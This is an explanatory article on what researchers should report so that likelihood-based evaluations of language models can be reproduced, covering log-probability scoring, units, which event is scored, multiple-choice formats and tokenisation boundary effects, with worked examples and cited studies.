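# What to Report So That Likelihood-Based Evaluations of Language Models Can Be Reproduced

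## What does a likelihood-based evaluation measure?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To write a reply, software picks one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. In a likelihood-based evaluation, the researcher instead supplies both a question and an answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. The aim is usually to detect a change, such as whether further training made the answer more likely.

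A language model processes text as tokens, each often a word or part of a word, and the program that splits text into tokens is a tokeniser. The context is the text that the model conditions on, and the continuation is the text whose probability the researcher computes. In an invented example, researchers give a model the context "The bridge was closed because of" and score two continuations, " ice" and " a structural fault", before and after a round of training. The opening space is part of each continuation. The tokeniser keeps " ice" as one token and splits the longer continuation into " a", " structural" and " fault".

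### Scoring a continuation

A model gives probabilities for one next token at a time, so the probability of a phrase has to come from the chain rule of probability:

P(" a structural fault" | context) = P(" a" | context) × P(" structural" | context + " a") × P(" fault" | context + " a structural")

The product of many small probabilities is unwieldy, so evaluators add their logarithms instead. The sum is the continuation's log-likelihood. It is zero when the model assigns the text a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as that probability falls.

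In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure as implemented in their widely used software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The steps below apply it to " a structural fault", with a context of six tokens.

1. Join context and continuation, and drop the final token, since nothing after it needs predicting. Eight tokens remain.
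2. Run the model once on those eight tokens. At each position it outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
3. Turn the last three rows of logits into log-probabilities with the log-softmax: from each logit, subtract the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits in that row. The probabilities in a row then add up to one.
4. From each row, pick out the entry for the token that comes next in the continuation: " a", then " structural", then " fault".
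5. Add the three entries.

One run is enough because the prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it. A one-token answer needs no extra run because the row that holds the score for " a" also holds the score for " ice".

These log-probabilities describe the model at temperature 1. Temperature is the number that sampling software divides the logits by before the softmax (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). A chatbot running at another temperature therefore samples its text from a different distribution than the one the evaluator scored.

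The invented results look like this.

| | A: " ice" | B: " a structural fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 3 |
| Bytes, including the opening space | 4 | 19 |
| Token log-probabilities before training | −3.0 | −2.0, −5.5, −0.9 |
| Token log-probabilities after training | −2.0 | −1.5, −4.0, −0.8 |
| Log-likelihood before | −3.0 | −8.4 |
| Log-likelihood after | −2.0 | −6.3 |
| Probability before | 4.98% | 0.022% |
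| Probability after | 13.53% | 0.184% |

### Units, and four ways to state a change

The logarithms in the table are natural ones, which makes their unit the nat. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest for compact language models, gives bits a concrete reading: they count how much storage a text would need under a compression scheme built on the model's probabilities. Answer B costs 12.1 bits before training and 9.1 after. (Contest entries compete on bits per byte, which adds an adjustment for length.)

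Even a detail as small as the base of the logarithm should be reported, because a reader who assumes the wrong base can badly misread the result. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) examined how Llama-2 chat models hold back a correct answer when the prompt forbids the word. It gives a mean log odds ratio of −3.055 for the 7-billion-parameter model and describes this as a more than thousandfold fall in the odds, which is correct in base ten. A reader who assumed natural logarithms would calculate a 21-fold fall.

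The likelihood change is the log-likelihood in the new condition minus the log-likelihood in a baseline condition, here the model before training. The choice of baseline determines what the change measures. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses the same subtraction for each token to describe the effect of adding a fixed bias to a model's logits. The bias alone would not describe this effect, because how much it changes a token's probability depends on the preceding text.

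With p₀ for the old probability and p₁ for the new, the same change has at least four common forms.

| Form | Formula | A: " ice" | B: " a structural fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log difference, in nats | ln p₁ − ln p₀ | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 2.7 times | 8.2 times |
| Percentage points | 100 × (p₁ − p₀) | +8.6 | +0.16 |
| Log-odds difference, in nats | ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] | +1.09 | +2.10 |

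Which answer training favoured depends on how the gain is measured. A gained about fifty times as much as B in percentage points, but B gained three times as much as A as a ratio. Both results are correct, and a paper that reported only one would give readers the opposite impression from a paper that reported only the other.

Percentage points fit questions about what users will see. In a thousand replies sampled straight from the model, " ice" would open about 86 more of them than before, and the full phrase " a structural fault" fewer than two more. Logarithmic measures fit questions about what changed inside the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to activation patching, a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another, makes the case for differences between two answers' logits. A component of the model can add the same amount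 to such a difference wherever it starts, while its effect on the probability depends on the starting level. (Between two tokens at the same position, a logit difference is also a log-probability difference, because the softmax subtracts the same constant from both.)

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026), a study of moral judgements, used a log scale for a related reason. The model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the test items, and Shi argued that shifts in probability would be negligible there while log shifts would stay meaningful. This holds only if the probabilities stay low after the shift. Answer A also starts below 0.1, but it gains 8.6 points. Shi's results also show that a large log shift can accompany a small change in behaviour. Altering the model's internal activations moved the log measure by about 2 on average in one group of items, but accuracy over all items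 rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

Reporting probabilities can still be useful. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model responsible for a task, reports probability differences as well as logit differences because logits can be misleading when neighbouring tokens take up much of the probability. A probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare.

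Log-odds are useful when a token's probability is close to 1. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. This is less than one percentage point and adds only 0.01 nats of log-probability, but it requires raising the token's logit by 9.22 with all others held fixed. The log-odds also rise by 9.22 nats, because raising one logit alone always raises that token's log-odds by the same amount. For rare events, changes in log-probability and log-odds are nearly the same, as with answer B, where both are 2.10 nats.

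None of the four forms is best for every purpose. The log difference is the logarithm of the ratio, so a reader who has either can calculate the other. But neither gives the change in percentage points or log-odds unless the reader also knows the starting probability. A gain of one nat could be a move from 5% to 13.6%, or from 0.01% to 0.027%. If a paper reports the log-likelihood in both conditions, readers can calculate all four forms.

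### Why score text instead of sampling it?

Sampling is closer to how people use a model, but it seldom produces rare outputs, which is the most obvious reason to score them instead. At answer B's original probability, a thousand sampled replies would contain no instance of it about 80% of the time. Estimating that probability to within 10% (one standard error) would take roughly 445,000 samples, whereas scoring it takes one run of the model.

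*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that when an event is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no instances of it, and a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for the probabilities it targets, which lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In both papers, the input is random and the model always emits its most likely token. Scoring a single context therefore does not give the event's probability across inputs, and both papers use special estimators.

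Rare behaviors matter because deployed models answer so many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from small tests how likely the worst query in a large deployment would be to draw out harmful instructions. They considered three stand-ins for that risk. The probability of one specific harmful sentence takes a single run of the model to compute, but may not track how often the model says something equally harmful in other words. The probability of a telling keyword partway through the sentence takes as little compute, but assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling many replies and checking each comes closest to measuring the risk itself, but takes the most compute. Jones and colleagues used the first two measures for most of their experiments. They reported their forecasting errors both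 as plain differences, which reveal misses among large probabilities, and on a log scale, which reveals misses among small ones.

Likelihoods also show shifts too small to change a model's answer. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight decision models, which take text and images and return probabilities over a fixed list of permitted answers, alongside five general-purpose models. It started from 5,323 tasks and made controlled changes to each, such as relabelling the options or adding a description that contradicted the image. When the decision models' chosen answer stayed the same, its probability still moved by an average of 2.92% when the option labels changed and 8.97% under contradictory descriptions, with the other changes in between. Under contradictory descriptions, the probability moved by 10% or more for about a third of these unchanged answers.

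Li and colleagues define the shift as the new probability minus the old, so their figures are percentage points, although "8.97%" on its own could be read as a relative change. Adding nine points to a probability of 50% multiplies it by 1.18, while adding nine points to 30% multiplies it by 1.3. The averages use absolute values, which ignore direction, so random variation alone would make them positive. A directional result gives better evidence of a real effect. Contradictory descriptions raised the probability of the wrong answer they pointed to by 6.06 points, even though the models did not switch to it.

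Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used the same sensitivity in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* to measure side effects of training on invented facts. They gave models questions of the form "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two endings. Before training, one model assigned a 3% probability to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real. That probability was 53% after one training method and 18% after another. Recording only the favoured answer would probably have shown no damage from the second method.

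Chauvin and colleagues wanted to detect when a company silently alters a model that it serves online. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of one token of output. Because these fluctuate between identical requests, the test compares averages over repeated requests. On deliberately modified models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use generated text. The test detected changes only modestly more accurately overall than the more expensive of these methods, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for its low price and its sensitivity to particular kinds of change.

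Model developers more routinely use likelihoods to choose between training recipes by testing them on small models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary benchmark scores with the likelihood of the correct answer, measured in bits per byte. On an average over 30 benchmarks, the likelihood measure from small models ranked pairs of larger models correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% for ordinary scores. It helped most on tasks where small models almost always fail, such as programming, because models that fail can still assign different likelihoods to the correct answer. However, it increased the error in predicting a large model's exact result on the reading test SQuAD from 7.6% to 27.8%.

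Biderman and colleagues make a similar distinction. Likelihoods suit weak models and models not trained to follow instructions, which may hold relevant knowledge but cannot produce a usable reply. Generated text is better evidence of how a model will serve its users. A rise in the likelihood of " a structural fault" is evidence about that exact string, and a claim about what the model would tell someone who asked why the bridge was shut needs further argument.

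### Rerunning and reinterpreting

Someone who doubts a published likelihood result can rerun the measurement by putting the same text through the same model and checking whether the numbers match. They can also reinterpret the result by computing something else from the original numbers, such as a ratio where the paper gave percentage points.

Repeating a measurement and reanalyzing its results require different information. Suppose the bridge study had published only "+8.6 points for A, +0.16 points for B", along with the model's identity, the code and the exact text. Anyone able to run both versions of the model could repeat the work and obtain the ratios, but only until the developer withdrew either version. If the study had instead published the table of token log-probabilities without identifying the model, any reader could compute all four forms of the change and see that the word "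 structural" accounts for 1.5 of B's 2.1 nats, but could not check that the log-probabilities were correct.

Biderman and colleagues recommend that researchers always release model outputs alongside their code. Others can then recalculate scores, test statistical significance or try another scoring rule without paying to run a large model again. The outputs also remain usable after a company retires the model behind an online service.

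## Which event was given a probability?

The phrase "the probability of the answer" can refer to several events, and training can make one of them more likely and another less likely. In the bridge example, the score for " ice" is the probability that the model's next token is " ice", whatever follows, so it includes replies that begin " ice on the deck" or " ice cream". To get the probability that the whole reply is " ice", a researcher has to multiply that score by the probability that the model stops after " ice". Suppose the probability of stopping there is 22.3% before training and 7.4% after, because the model learned to write longer answers.

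| Scored event | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The reply begins with " ice" | 4.98% | 13.53% |
| The whole reply is " ice" | 1.11% | 1.01% |
| The reply begins with " a" | 13.5% | 22.3% |
| The reply begins with " a structural fault" | 0.022% | 0.184% |
| " ice", as a share of the two scored answers | 99.6% | 98.7% |

Replies that begin with " ice" became almost three times as likely, but the one-word reply became slightly less likely. The share of " ice" relative to " a structural fault" also fell, because the probability of " a structural fault" started much lower but rose by a larger factor. A paper could report any of these as the change in the probability of "ice".

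### Where the answer ends

Whether to score the end of the text matters most when one candidate is the beginning of another. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computes the probability of each reply when a model is asked for a random whole number. If a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, "17" begins with the token "1", so the probability of that token also includes every reply of "17". The paper therefore multiplies each number's probability by the probability that the model stops immediately after it.

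When the end token is scored, the candidates are separate, complete answers, and a reader can compare their probabilities or add them up. Without it, a score is only the probability that a reply begins with the candidate's text. The Language Model Evaluation Harness does not score an end token unless the researcher adds one to the continuation, so by default its scores only describe how replies begin.

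Researchers also have to choose what counts as a stop. Ansari counted the end-of-text token, the markers that close a chat turn, and one or two line breaks as stops. A chat model might have carried on writing after a line break, and Ansari notes that counting line breaks could inflate the results for such models.

One string can also come from several token sequences. Ansari added the probabilities of two spellings of each number, with and without an opening space, but left out unusual splits such as "1" followed by "7" where the tokeniser has a single token for "17". The total is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the model writes the number. Similarly, any score for a single token sequence is exact for that sequence but a lower bound for the string.

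### Other words for the same answer

A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea, so a correct answer can score badly because a synonym gets more of the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In one of its examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Whirlpool bath", "Coffee cup", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a correct answer that is not on the list, and leave little for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picked "Canada" when the other option was written "U.S. of A."

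To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, from 57.6% to 53.5%. As a control, on a test of cause and effect, they scored the premise after each of two answers instead of each answer after the premise. This removed the competition, because the scored string was the same both times, and all the scoring methods did well. The result is good evidence that competition caused much of the original problem, at least on that test.

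Competition between phrases can also distort a measured change. Suppose the bridge model gave " structural damage" a probability of 0.30% before training and 0.10% after, because the training texts used "fault" more often than "damage". The string " a structural fault" became eight times as likely, yet the combined probability of the two phrases fell from 0.32% to 0.28%. A reader who saw only the score for " a structural fault" would probably think the model had learned a cause, when only its wording had changed.

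*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as a sum over the listed options:

competition = Σ [P(any synonym of the option, or the option itself) − P(the option itself)]

The paper gives a test that doesn't require listing every synonym, which would be impossible. Competition cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, because adding all of it to the runner-up would still leave the runner-up behind. If a model gives one option 70%, another 25% and everything else 5%, competition cannot change the winner. In the bridge example before training, about 95% of the probability lies outside the two answers and the gap between them is under five points, so the test cannot rule out a change of winner.

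For short answers, researchers can score several spellings together. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest to detect false statements about images, pooled five forms of "True" that differed in capitalization and in the opening space, and did the same for "False". The method adds the probabilities of the forms and then takes the logarithm. Adding the log-probabilities instead would multiply the probabilities, which does not give the chance of getting one form or another. A pooled score covers only the forms in the pool, so a paper has to list them. No list can include every way to express an idea in a full sentence, so the pooled score is a lower bound on the idea's probability.

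### First tokens

Scoring only the first token of each answer takes little compute, but it reverses the ranking in the bridge example. The token " a" beats " ice" before training (−2.0 against −3.0) and after it (−1.5 against −2.0), although the full string " a structural fault" is far less likely than " ice" both times. First-token scoring counts the probability of every answer that begins with the word "a", including " a flood" and " a lorry fire", toward " a structural fault". Given " a", the probability of " structural fault" was only 0.17% before training and 0.82% after.

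A first-token score is evidence about an answer only if no other likely reply begins with the same token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the five ratings that a model can give in G-Eval, a method of grading text with a language model. Putting a space before each rating made all five begin with the same space token on all seven models tested, so every rating got the same score. On one model, this change also raised the options' combined first-token probability from about 0.00001 to 0.994, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

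When a model explains before it answers, its first token may reflect little more than its usual phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to school mathematics problems with less likely tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, but its answers were correct almost equally often with either. In the version without instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% to 55%, so the first token carried some information about the result.

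### Labels, and shares of the listed options

Multiple-choice tests come in two formats, both common according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). In the cloze format, the researcher scores the full text of each answer as a continuation of the question. The prompt doesn't include the other answers, so their order cannot affect the scores. In the choice format, the prompt lists the answers and the researcher scores only their labels, such as A or B.

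A label's probability supports a claim about which answer the model picks from that list in that order. It does not show that the model would produce the answer without seeing the list. The cloze format comes closer to showing that, but the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed evaluation standard, that the cloze format also cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

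Researchers often divide each option's probability by the total for all the options. The resulting share can be far from the probability of the model giving that answer. In one of Ansari's checks, a small Qwen3 model had to choose a number from 1 to 30, and the number 15 received 58% of the probability on valid answers. But valid answers made up only 15% of the probability on all replies, so the model would reply "15" about 9% of the time.

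Guo and colleagues found a more extreme case. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On one item, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on the letter A. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths, yet dividing each one's probability by that total gives an ordinary-looking distribution. When the model generated text freely, it answered the quoted question first and gave its forecast, 50, on the next line.

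Those forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions that a reader model got right from those it got wrong. Guo and colleagues measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62, though the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant guess of 50%.

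Shares can still be useful when the total is tiny. The same paper examined a confidence measure in the software library lm-polygraph that is based on how likely a model is to call its own answer "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically received less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but the share of that total on "True" still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. A paper that reports shares should therefore also report the total and check the shares against whatever they are meant to predict.

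The label with the highest probability may not be what the model would write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) examines the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary. On MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a valid label on only 9.5% of questions and the correct label on 6.4%. Comparing only the four labels gave an accuracy of 63.1%, so on most of the questions scored as correct, the model's most likely first token was not a label.

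Beginning the model's reply with a phrase that ends "my answer is:" raised the rate of valid labels to 99.3%, but for Phi-4-14B the rate rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Even a valid label may not be the model's answer, since a reply that starts with "A" could continue "A possible answer could be C".

When Guo and colleagues had the three Qwen3 models answer the reading questions directly, the most probable label matched the letter the model wrote whenever the software could find one. The prompt seems to matter more than the method, which is a reason to report how often the top token was a permitted label for the prompt used.

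### The context is part of the event

A chat model's context contains more than the question. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. The context may also contain a system prompt, which gives standing instructions, and few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the one being tested.

The template alone can determine the result. With the default template, the small Qwen3 model in Ansari's study assigned a probability of 0.99965 to opening a block of reasoning and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to all the valid numbers together. Ansari changed the template to close the block before scoring. Guo and colleagues traced another failure to templates that left out the final space or line break. With these templates, Mistral-7B's most likely next token was often a bare space, and on most of the other items an answer letter. Adding the space put a digit at the scored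 position. Placing an instruction in the system prompt instead helped only some models. On six of eight, the permitted numbers still typically had less than half the probability.

Few-shot examples also need to be reported, because a reader can't tell from "five-shot" alone which examples the researcher used, or in what order. Gu and colleagues fix five examples for each test and balance the correct labels among them, so that the examples don't bias the model towards answering A. They also put a space before each label in the list, because most tokenisers treat "A" at the start of a line and " A" after a space as different tokens.

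The two conditions being compared sometimes need different contexts. Models without instruction tuning may not follow a chat template, so Ansari gave them two solved examples and an opening "A:". For the comparison, Ansari used replies from the tuned models that already began "Answer: ". Otherwise, the measured effect of tuning would have included the effect of prompting only the untuned models to answer immediately.

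### Two cases

The best-known dispute over which event to score concerned MMLU. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower there than in its developers' paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face tested eight models with three implementations of MMLU, all with five examples in each prompt.

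| Implementation | How it decides the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Most likely of the four labels | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM (Stanford) | Label that the model generates | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Evaluation Harness, January 2023 | Most likely full answer, label plus text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA-65B ranked first under the original code and HELM but below Falcon-40B under the Harness. The original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points on any model, so scoring labels and reading generated labels gave similar accuracy in this setting. The prompts also differed in small ways, such as a line naming the subject, so the scored event may not explain the whole gap. The Harness's developers later changed their version to match the original.

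Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, removed that doubt by using standardised prompts and changing the scoring. Llama-2-70B's score on the medical test MedQA rose from 25.1% by label to 50.8% by full answer, while its HellaSwag score fell from 82.3% to 64.8%. On OpenBookQA, the scoring method reversed a ranking. Mistral-7B beat Llama-2-70B by label (64.6% to 61.2%) but lost by full answer (54.0% to 65.4%).

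In the second case, Biderman and colleagues ran ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in both formats, without examples. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cloze format | Choice format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The 95% margins are under three points either way, so most of these differences are much too large to be noise. Mixtral's lead over GPT-NeoX grew from 19 points to 55. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX's completions and concluded that it was failing to follow the format, so its near-random score does not mean that it knew no science.

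When researchers move from cloze to choice, they change both the prompt, which now lists the options, and the scored event, which is now the label instead of the answer text. Biderman and colleagues isolated the second change on MMLU by listing the options in both conditions and changing only what they scored. Scoring labels instead of answer text raised Mixtral's accuracy from 59.7% to 67.1% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 29.1% to 25.4%.

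The choice format complicates studies of training because models learn the format during training. Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, and found that its choice-format score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, while its cloze score was already informative. A jump in the choice-format score at that point would look like a gain in knowledge but could come largely from learning to answer with a letter.

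Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the higher score, which is fair to both weak and strong models. But if the better format changes between two versions of a model, their scores are based on different events. The paper's results table marks which scores came from the choice format, but other publications have been less clear. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B had published scores of 78.6% and 60.2% on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", the first in choice format and the second in cloze.

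### Wording that identifies the event

*JET* (2026), a method of scoring answers by their token probabilities, is a good example of a precise description. It places the answer's text, not a label, directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and scores the tokens of that text. It computes each probability over the full vocabulary, without changing the temperature or filtering out unlikely tokens.

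For the bridge example, the context could read: "The exact text 'The bridge was closed because of', with no space at the end, no chat template, no system prompt and no examples." Any of the following would then identify one event, at temperature 1 and over the full vocabulary:

- **Opening of a reply:** "The probability that the next three tokens are ' a', ' structural' and ' fault', whatever follows."
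- **Complete reply:** "The probability that the next three tokens are ' a', ' structural' and ' fault', and that the fourth is the end-of-text token."
- **Any of several wordings:** "The summed probability of the complete replies ' a structural fault' and ' structural damage', each in the tokeniser's default split and followed by the end-of-text token."
- **First token:** "The probability that the next token is ' a', which also counts every other reply that begins with that token."
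- **Share:** "The probability that the reply begins with ' ice', divided by the summed probability that it begins with ' ice' or ' a structural fault'. That sum was 5.0% before training and 13.7% after."

When the probability is for an answer's label instead of its text, the prompt has to list the answers. The report can then describe it as "the probability that the next token is ' B', after a prompt that lists ' ice' as A and ' a structural fault' as B and ends with 'Answer:'", and should include the full prompt beside this description.

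## How was the text split into tokens, and how much context did each token see?

Two researchers can score the same answer to the same question and still give the model different input. A model receives text as a list of token identifiers, which are numbers for the tokens in its vocabulary, and the same text can correspond to several lists. If the text is long, the researcher must also decide how much of it the model is given when it predicts each token.

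### Where the context stops and the continuation starts

Spaces cause the most common problem. *Token healing*, a documentation page for the Guidance library, which controls what models write, runs GPT-2's tokeniser on "This is a fine day." in two ways.

| Input to the tokeniser | Token identifiers |
|---|---|
| "This is a " and "fine day.", separately | 1212, 318, 257, 220 and 38125, 1110, 13 |
| "This is a fine day.", whole | 1212, 318, 257, 3734, 1110, 13 |

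Tokenising the two parts separately gives a token for a bare space (220) and then "fine" without a space (38125), while tokenising the whole text gives the single token " fine" (3734). GPT-2 was trained on whole texts, so its training data often had 3734 in such places and seldom had 220 followed by 38125, which is the sequence a researcher scores after tokenising the parts separately.

Separate tokenisation is safe only if this holds:

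encode(context) + encode(continuation) = encode(context + continuation)

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the context ends partway through a token. Llama 3.2 1B gives the text " natural language processing" a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ in its standard split. Cutting the text into " natural language processin" and "g" lowers the probability to 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵, a drop of 17.2 nats in log-probability for the same characters. In the training data, " processing" was always one token, so the token " process" followed by "in" is evidence that the word is something else, and the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

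In multiple-choice tests, the space before the answer's label causes a milder form of the problem. Llama 3.1's tokeniser has one identifier for "D" (35) and another for " D" (423). A researcher can end the prompt with "Answer:" and score " D", or end it with "Answer: " and score "D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models and found that scoring the space with the label gave higher MMLU accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The choice also changed which model scored highest. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the label. Both margins are under a point, so a small change in scores could reverse the ranking, but on HellaSwag the same choice changed Qwen 2.5 72B's score by more than 11 points.

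One of the paper's checks supports the explanation. Llama 3.1's tokeniser always splits " 1" into a space and "1", so the two conventions produce the same tokens when the labels are numbers. With these labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% under both conventions.

Ending the context with a complete word and no trailing space avoids the problem in English, because tokenisers attach each space to the word after it. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fell inside a token, across seven tokenisers. In German, which has compound words, the range was 3% to 38%. In computer code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokeniser except Gemma's.

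The same study measured the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying its opening words, cut at a word boundary that fell inside a token. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the cut was moved back to the nearest token boundary, and larger models did no better. Every prompt had a bad cut, so these figures show how serious the problem is when it occurs, and the boundary counts are a better guide to how often it could occur.

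### Repairing the boundary

The Language Model Evaluation Harness deals with the English case by a rule. If a context ends in spaces, Biderman and colleagues explain, the software moves them to the start of the continuation. lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, its documentation for developers, gives the context "hello" and the continuation " world" as the model to follow. The code then works like this:

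1. Tokenise the context and continuation as one text.
2. Tokenise the context alone and count its tokens.
3. Skip that many tokens in the joint list, and score the rest.

The method works when the joint list begins with the same tokens as the context alone, but the count is wrong when a token straddles the boundary. The Chinese sentence 它是一个群岛 means "it is an archipelago", and Qwen3's tokeniser has a single token for 是一个, "is an". If the context is 它是 ("it is") and splits into two tokens, the whole sentence has three: 它, 是一个 and 群岛. Skipping two leaves only 群岛, "archipelago", so the score omits 一个 ("an"), which belongs to the continuation. In the "processin" example, the context has four tokens and the whole text has three, which leaves nothing to score.

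Token healing is a different repair, which *The Art of Prompt Design* (Lundberg and Ribeiro, 2023) describes for generated text. The software removes the last token or tokens of the prompt, then lets the model choose only tokens whose text begins with the removed characters. Guidance gives the example of a prompt that ends in "http:". GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "://", so a lone colon is evidence that no slashes follow, and without healing GPT-2 writes a space after it.

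Healing and the Harness's rule give different scores. Suppose the context in the bridge example ended with a space. Under the Harness's rule, the space joins the answer, and " ice" keeps its probability of 4.98% before training and 13.53% after. Healing treats the space as given, so it divides by the probability that the next token begins with a space. If that probability is 98% before training and 99% after, the healed scores are 5.08% and 13.67%. The divisor is the same for every answer to one question, so it cannot change their ranking. But it can change a measured effect of training, and the change could be large if the removed characters were unlikely.

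Xu and colleagues had mixed results with healing. They got 100% accuracy on the repetition task with the method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025). This method considers every token sequence that covers the prompt's text instead of backing up by a fixed amount. It preserves the model's distribution over text, except for any probability the model assigns to token sequences that the tokeniser would never produce.

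### Word probabilities that add up to more than one

When a tokenizer attaches the space to the front of a word, the token marks where the word starts but not where it ends. The probability of " mat" therefore includes texts in which the next token is "ron" and the word is "matron". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that, as a result, the probabilities of all possible next words can sum to more than one.

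Let a word be one token that begins with a space, followed by any number of tokens that do not. Suppose a model gives " mat" a probability of 1, and then gives "ron" a probability of 1 after it. By the chain rule:

P("mat") = 1

P("matron") = 1 × 1 = 1

These are two different words, and their probabilities add up to 2. One such case is enough for the proof, but less extreme models have the same problem, because the probability of each longer word is also counted toward any shorter word it starts with.

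As a result, "matron" can never score higher than "mat", even in "I was a matron in France", where it is far more plausible. The implausibility of "mat" instead lowers the score of the next word, since " in" has to share probability with "ron".

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Let B be the set of tokens that can begin a new word, plus the end-of-text token. Then:

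P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × P(next token is in B | context + word) / P(next token is in B | context)

The numerator of the fraction is the probability that the word ends there. The denominator accounts for the previous word having already ended. Both come from the same run of the model as the original score.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to " mat" and 0.6 to " nurse" as the next token after "I was a". After " mat", it assigns 0.9 to "ron" and 0.1 to the word ending there. The denominator is 1 because both tokens that can follow "I was a" begin a word.

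| Word | Uncorrected | Probability that the word stops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| matron | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.36 | | 1.00 |

The correction can also affect how much a likelihood changes. In the bridge example, suppose training makes the model write "iced" and "iceberg" less often, so the probability that the word stops after " ice" rises from 80% to 95%. Suppose also that the denominator rises from 98% to 99%. The probability that the next word is "ice" then rises from 4.06% to 12.99%, a gain of 1.16 nats, compared with 1.00 without the correction.

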